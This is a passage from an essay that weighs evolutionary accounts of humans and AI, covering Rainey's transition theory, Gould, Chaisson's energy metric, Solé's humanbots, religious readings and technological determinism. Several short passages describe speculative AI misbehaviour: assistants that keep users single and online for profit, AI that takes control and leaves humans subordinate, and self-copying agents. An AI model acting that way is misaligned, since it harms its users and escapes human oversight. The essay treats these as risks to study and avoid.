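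How well this works depends on how much of the assistant's learning survives each upgrade. With two upgrades a year, an assistant goes through 50 in one human generation. If each upgrade preserves 99 per cent of what the assistant has learned, about 61 per cent of the original learning is left at the end, compared with about 8 per cent if each preserves 95 per cent. The assistant could relearn some of what it lost from the same user, but only while she was alive.

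A more serious difficulty is that companies copy the software and can send an update to every user overnight, regardless of how many children each user has. If an update makes A and B behave alike, the differences between families disappear, and selection has nothing left to act on. Rainey applies a strict standard to gut microbes, saying they would form a unit of selection with their human hosts if every baby got them from its mother and no others arrived later. Assistants don't meet that standard because they often receive updates, which are equivalent to microbes that arrive later.

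What benefits the software may also not benefit its user. A microbe that can pass only from mother to child does badly if it harms the mother, but one that spreads between strangers, as software does, can make its host ill and still do well. An assistant that kept its users single and online might earn its company more than one that helped them raise families, and the company would then sell more copies of it.

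A law could remove some of these difficulties by tying each assistant to one family and restricting updates. But such a law would go far beyond the simple copying rule Rainey describes, and governments would have to keep it in force for centuries. On present evidence, his mechanism is possible in principle, but AI does not spread that way now.

Rainey's 2026 paper suggests a version that suits companies better. Businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, training and decisions were all in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, hire people there and get a daughter company much like its parent. Restaurant chains already do something similar with a manual. If a company could reproduce this way every year, the five generations in the table would take five years instead of 125.

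This kind of evolution would be faster and more plausible, but it is doubtful that it would make humans and AI one individual, because employees go home at night, can resign, and do not pass their jobs on to their children. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. The staff would then be more like replaceable parts than partners who reproduce together with the machine.

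### Parts of a larger whole, without superintelligence

Neither the family version nor the business version requires a Singularity. Even a modest program could take part in Rainey's transition if it affected how many children people had and was then passed on to those children. If superintelligence arrives this century, it will probably overtake the family version, because only three or four human generations will have passed.

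Humans would also survive, which sets the theory apart from Moravec's, but they would survive as parts of a larger unit, and Rainey worries about what role they would have. In Kurzweil's merger, the enhanced person gains abilities and stays in charge. Rainey points out that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that began the association will keep control. The better coordinator may take over, and humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. In his 2023 essay, he expects that people living in such a union would have little awareness of having once been independent, though people today would probably be horrified to see it.

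Hochberg is calmer about the change. The Max Planck Institute quotes him as saying that it would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions also reduced autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the resulting organisms but less comforting for their parts, since a stable body can get rid of its cells whenever that helps the body. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), both men want people to study past transitions so that they can steer this one and keep their agency.

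Rainey's most practical warning is about manipulation. A political party or religious group could tell its followers to use only an AI trained to support its goals, and a state could interfere with what parents pass on. In the numerical example, natural selection takes 125 years to raise assistant A from 20 to 43 per cent of families, but a government that issued every child's device could raise it to 100 per cent in a single generation. The government could do this even if no new evolutionary individual emerged, so the warning deserves attention even from people who reject the rest of the theory.

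## Objections to describing the transition as evolution

Rainey and Hochberg use "evolution" in biologists' technical sense. Many other theorists also use it for a long series of changes that produced humans and will now produce a successor. Critics object that evolution has no next stage, that biology limits what technology can do to people, that the story is religious in form, and that it makes human decisions look inevitable.

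### Evolution without a ladder

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that evolution generally tends towards progress. In *Full House* (1996) he accepted that the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but he thought chance could explain this. Life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so a lineage changing at random from there could become more complex but hardly any simpler.

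Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum level of complexity. In each period, every lineage moves one step up or down at random, or stays put if a step down would take it below the minimum. After 100 periods, the average lineage is about 7.5 steps up and the most complex is about 34 steps up. After 400 periods, the figures are about 15 and 68. A plot of only the most complex lineage would show a steady climb, although no lineage has any tendency to rise and the minimum is still the most common level. Gould pointed out that bacteria remain the most common form of life.

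In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of animals started again from an early point, chance events would change its course and humans would almost certainly not appear. On this view, evolution has no fixed sequence that leads from apes to humans and then to a successor. This counts against Kurzweil's six epochs and Sutton's four stages, which both present intelligent machines as the latest step in a sequence as old as the universe.

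Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, gave the best biological reply, arguing that evolution may be more repeatable than Gould thought. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a single lens, and crows and apes separately became good at solving problems. But repetition helps a forecaster only with events that have happened before, and we know of only one case of advanced technology emerging.

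Gould's random walk does not explain technology either. In that walk, reaching twice the complexity takes four times as long, whereas computing power per dollar doubled faster and faster for most of the twentieth century. Gould thought culture differed from biological evolution because people pass on what they learn and combine inventions from separate traditions, which lets improvements accumulate. He preferred the term "cultural change" because "cultural evolution" invited confusion. A theorist can therefore accept what Gould wrote about animals and still expect technology to advance, but cannot cite the history of life as evidence that it will.

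The case for altering people does not depend on a belief in progress. Verdoux (2009) argues in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* that people can have a moral duty to pursue enhancement even if historical progress is an illusion and the future looks bleak. Gould's objection does not undermine Roden's theory either, because Roden claims only that posthumans are possible.

### Askland on "directed evolution"

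Supporters of enhancement often call it "directed evolution". The idea goes back at least to 1960, when Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined the word "cyborg", wrote that humans were already taking part in their own evolution. In 2011 the law scholar Andrew Askland called the phrase a misnomer. In his abstract, most of which appears in ASU News' *Professor's article published in international journal*, he argues that evolution has no goal on most accounts, while transhumanism is all about goals. He adds that transhumanists want to cut people off from their evolutionary past and begin an "entirely self-engineered future", rather than manage human evolution.

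A process can have a goal and still be evolution. Dog breeders have goals, and Darwin began *The Origin of Species* with a chapter on domestic breeding. Chemists use the term "directed evolution" for a method that won Frances Arnold a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They make many random variants of an enzyme, keep the ones that do the desired job best, and repeat with those. The chemists supply the goal, but the enzyme still improves through variation, inheritance and selection.

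Those three conditions are a better test of evolution than the absence of a goal. A surgeon who fits the same implant in a thousand patients is doing engineering, not evolution, because the patients' children do not inherit it. Metanexus' *H+*, a transhumanist's reply to a critic, calls changes of this kind "further evolution" and predicts that implants and other technologies will make our chromosomes "almost vestigial". Askland's objection is valid against that usage, Kurzweil's merger and most of Carvalko's implants. It is weaker against Blackmore, who describes copying and selection among machines, and it fails against Rainey's proposal, in which children would inherit what their parents' devices had learned.

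### Chaisson's measure of complexity

Restoring the idea of an evolutionary ladder would require a single scale for ranking bacteria, people and machines. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed one in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015). His measure, energy rate density, is the energy that passes through each kilogram of a system every second, and he argues that it has risen with complexity for nearly 14 billion years. An adult brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.35 kilograms, so it has an energy rate density of about 15 watts per kilogram. The Sun gives off vastly more energy but has so much mass that its value is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram.

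Most of the figures below come from Chaisson's *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), and the laptop figure comes from his *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014). The physician Ken Solis quotes Chaisson's figures for the bacterium and the bare chip in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric* (2023).

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
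| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Average plant | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Human society, per kilogram of people | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| A common soil bacterium at its most active | 1,000 |
| Jet airliner | 2,700 |
| Pentium II computer chip | 10,000,000 |

Much of this order matches what most people would expect, with exceptions such as the bacterium, which scores more than sixty times as high as the brain. Chaisson explains that the bacterium is very active when food is plentiful and turns into a dormant spore when food is scarce. Solis answers that another bacterium, *E. coli*, scores about 100 and does not form spores.

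Solis also finds the argument circular. Chaisson concluded that the Pentium chip was more complex than a human brain because its score was higher, without checking the score against any other measure of complexity. The score also counts wasted energy, so an inefficient machine can look more complex than an efficient one that does the same work. However, Chaisson claims only a broad trend across large categories, expects many exceptions, and warns that the score does not measure intelligence.

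The chip's score depends heavily on what counts as the chip. A Pentium II used roughly 30 watts, so a score of ten million implies a mass of three thousandths of a gram, far less than the whole piece of silicon weighs. For complete computers, Chaisson's figures rise from 6.4 watts per kilogram for the ENIAC of the 1940s to 32 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, then fall to 28 for a MacBook. From the ENIAC to the MacBook, the score rose about fourfold, while computing speed, the ability that matters to Vinge and Kurzweil, rose at least several hundred thousandfold, from about 5,000 additions a second to billions. One of Nvidia's recent racks of 72 AI processors uses about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.36 tonnes, so it scores only 88, slightly less than Chaisson's average car.

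### From a trend to a forecast

A trend supports a forecast if we know what causes it and have reason to think the cause will continue. Chaisson suggests that energy flows in an expanding universe cause complexity to rise. Complex systems do need energy, but we cannot predict from that which ones will appear. His measure of complexity, power per kilogram, rose from 2,600 to 8,200 watts per kilogram across five generations of American fighter jets, so faster aircraft would continue the trend as well as new minds would.

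Chaisson is inconsistent about direction and prediction. He denies that his curve implies any direction and thinks it is probably the sum of countless S-curves. Yet he defines evolution as "any process of ascent with change", which builds an upward direction into the definition. Darwin's phrase was "descent with modification". *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson 2012) expresses scepticism about forecasting but calls new forms of complexity "destined to supplant humanity as the most complex system known". Two years later, he wrote only that some of them might "perhaps eventually" do so. His data support the later claim better. Energy use per kilogram has often increased, which makes further increases plausible but does not show that anything will replace us.

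He also doubts that the Singularity would be special, comparing it with the origin of life and the first many-celled organisms. Unlike Vinge, he thinks people and machines might coexist to their mutual benefit.

Evolutionary biology can also suggest how to build AI, without implying that AI is the next stage of life. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, compares current machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined natural selection with genetics. Biologists later added to that theory by studying how bodies develop, and Erden thinks AI researchers can learn from their findings. Erden is most concerned that neural networks can lose the ability to do an old task when trained on a new one, and that their parts are hard to understand or alter separately.

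Living things can often change one part without disrupting others. Some freshwater sticklebacks lost their pelvic spines because of a change in the DNA that switches on a particular gene in the pelvis, but the gene still works in the rest of the fish. A machine with similarly independent parts might learn a new skill without losing an old one. Erden argues that this approach could turn the Singularity from speculation into "a grounded prospect".

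Gould's objection concerns where evolution is heading, so it does not apply to this argument about how a learning system could work. However, Erden underestimated current methods. He expected their weaknesses to be a serious barrier to AI that expands human knowledge, but neural networks have since produced new mathematics, including results OpenAI released in October 2026. The weaknesses may matter more for a household robot, which has to learn the layout of each new kitchen without forgetting how to cook.

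### Solé on biological limits

Even if technology keeps advancing, human biology may not allow the changes that some theorists expect. In *Rise of the humanbot* (2017), the complex systems researcher Ricard Solé argues that evolutionary and structural constraints might prevent most or all of three predicted achievements: immortality, minds expanded by implants, and intelligent machines. He still expects technology to change people's lives profoundly, but in a different way.

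Later research gives some support to his doubts about the body. In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen more slowly since 1990 than before. Curing one disease adds only a few years of life when several others would soon cause death. The study showed that treating diseases one by one brings smaller and smaller gains, but it did not show that ageing is impossible to slow.

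Implants face a similar difficulty. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at about ten bits of information a second, although their senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and each carries about one bit because English is so predictable. If the brain sets this limit, a faster connection to a computer would not make a person think faster. Kurzweil could answer that the artificial part of the mind would do most of the thinking. But then it would be harder to show that the person had become more intelligent, because the biological part would have changed little.

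Solé's doubts about intelligent machines were the least successful part of his argument. In 2017 he thought the requirements for building one had probably not yet been met. AI systems now prove major theorems and complete long programming tasks, so whatever limits human brains has not stopped machines from matching or exceeding people at much intellectual work. A remaining objection is that machines use far more energy than brains, and that a superintelligence might need more than an industrial country can supply. One reader replied to Jesse's post *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* that even a machine using 10,000 times as much power as a brain could be affordable. It would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs about $16 an hour at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, comparable to the minimum wage in some American states.

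Biological limits are a serious problem for Kurzweil and for the later stages of Carvalko's theory, because both require large changes to living people. They matter much less to Moravec and Sutton, who think humanity's successors can be separate machines. If people are hard to improve and machines are not, a merger becomes less likely and replacement more likely.

### Long bonds with simple robots

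Solé proposes that the more realistic change is a lasting bond between a person and a robot that learns and communicates but need not be intelligent. He calls the pair a "humanbot". He compares such pairs on three scales: the person's mental complexity, the robot's mental complexity, and the strength of the emotional tie.

People can form strong ties even to simple robots, such as Sony's robot dog AIBO. Owners could encourage or discourage its behaviour by tapping a sensor on its head, so each dog gradually acquired its own habits. When repairs became impossible, some owners held funerals for their dogs. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, responds to touch and learns names. In studies of people with dementia, it reduced anxiety and helped them communicate with other patients.

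Solé then imagines a robot that can hold a conversation and has spent years with someone who is losing her memory. It reminds her of names at first, then of events, and eventually holds much of what she once knew about her life. Her memories and the robot's records become so entangled that it is unclear where one mind ends and the other begins. He suggests this could be a new kind of evolutionary transition.

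The pair might come close to sharing a mind by Shi's standards, but it would leave no offspring and so would not be an evolutionary individual in Rainey's sense. Solé's proposal therefore describes a large change in how people live, but calling that change "evolutionary" adds little.

Since 2017, language models have achieved the conversational part of Solé's proposal, mostly without a robot. They can talk fluently, and some services keep records of earlier conversations with a user. People soon became attached to them. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Solé expected simple robots to matter because intelligent ones were out of reach, but people now form bonds with systems that can outperform them at many tasks.

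### Midgley and Geraci on religious patterns

The philosopher Mary Midgley noticed in *Evolution as a Religion* (1985) that scientists' popular books often ended with prophecies their science did not support. One of her examples was William Day, who predicted that a new species, "Omega man", would emerge from humanity, possibly with the help of machines. Midgley blamed what she called the escalator fallacy, the belief that evolution carries life steadily upwards from the first cells to humans and beyond. She traced this picture to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck and Herbert Spencer, whereas Darwin pictured evolution as a branching bush.

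Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He had visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, and he found the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In outline, the parallels are:

| Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Good struggles against evil | Intelligence struggles against the limits of the body |
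| Believers feel out of place in the present world | Bodies age, and brains think slowly and forget |
| God will soon make a new world | Intelligent machines will soon transform this one |
| The saved will live there in perfected bodies | People will live on as software or in artificial bodies |

Geraci also argued that such promises can bring researchers prestige and funding.

A prediction can resemble religious belief and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked this kind of theory partly because it reminded him of biblical creation, but later observations supported it. Kurzweil insists that his expectations come from studying technological trends, not from looking for a substitute for faith, and whether they are right depends on those trends.

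The comparison is more useful for identifying claims that may rest on hope rather than evidence. If people expect the Singularity because they fear death, for example, they should tend to predict that it will arrive just in time to save them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 predictions about AI and found no such tendency. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI within 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they made the prediction. This pattern is a reason to distrust the dates, but it does not suggest that fear of death produced them.

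Kurzweil's other claims look more vulnerable. He has decades of data on the price of computing, but no comparable evidence that superhuman minds will care for people who refuse enhancement, or that intelligence will fill the universe. Those two claims also most resemble religious promises. Midgley's complaint applies to them in full because it concerns both the lack of evidence and the origin of the story.

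Geraci's pattern fits Kurzweil and Moravec well, but Vinge less so, since he thought the Singularity might kill everyone. It hardly fits Roden or Rainey, who do not promise salvation. Chaisson does not promise it either, but he offers cosmic evolution as a "comprehensive worldview for the new millennium", which is more than an account of energy flows can provide.

### Evolution and inevitability

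Askland also has a political objection, ASU News reports: he thinks the evolutionary metaphor wrongly suggests that transhumanist changes are inevitable. He argues that if we find some enhancements persuasive, we will be choosing to alter ourselves and perhaps imposing the results on our children. Vaccari (2013), a philosopher of technology, likewise treats directed evolution as a central narrative in the promotion of such changes.

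Chaisson considers whether people should halt the growth of machines and concludes from his rising curves that "we should not, indeed could not". But in the same article he warns that if energy use from non-renewable sources keeps growing by 2 per cent a year, waste heat alone could warm the Earth by 3°C in about 280 years. He urges people to switch to solar power and does not call this trend unstoppable. If people can change course on energy despite a rising curve, a similar curve for machines does not show that machines are beyond our control.

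Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Sutton's four steps to an inevitable succession come close to this view. "The future of AI is already written", a 2025 essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, defends it openly. The essay compares humanity to a stream running downhill rather than a captain steering a ship. Its evidence includes inventions that several people made independently and similar technologies that arose in societies with no contact with each other. Conway Morris makes the same kind of argument about eyes.

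Independent invention shows that a discovery often does not depend on one person, but it shows much less about who will use the discovery, for what purpose and under which laws. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people with power choose which technologies to develop, and that different choices can spread the benefits more widely. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, including the idea that AI will determine its own future. In their 2026 article with Rishi Bommasani, they call for institutional reform, which would make little sense if institutions could not affect the outcome.

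In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the determinists a better argument. He argued that people may be free to reject a technology, but those who do can lose out in military and economic competition. This can happen even if nobody believes in progress. Japan's rulers limited the use of guns for more than two centuries, until the arrival of American warships in 1853 showed how far the country had fallen behind.

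An example shows how a choice can look like a law of nature. Suppose ten companies can each release a risky AI system. Each release earns the company $5 million and costs every company, including the one responsible, $1 million. Whatever the others do, a company gains $4 million by releasing its system. If all ten do so, each loses $5 million overall, whereas each would have broken even if none had. A fine of more than $4 million per release would reverse every company's decision, so the releases are not inevitable, though an outsider might conclude that they were.

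Governments can fine companies within their borders, but no world government can fine rival states. Countries have still held back some technologies. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet no case of a cloned human has been confirmed. A determinist can fairly reply that a cloned child gives a country no advantage over its rivals, whereas advanced AI might give it a very large one. Restraint in AI would therefore be harder, and agreements would have to include the strongest competitors.

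The charge of making decisions look inevitable is justified against Sutton, and against Carvalko when he calls a computerised anatomy "A Matter Of When, Not If". It does not apply to writers who use evolutionary language to identify what people would have to control. Hendrycks warns about natural selection among AI systems because he wants people to change the competition that drives it. In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry used evolutionary biology to argue for a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.
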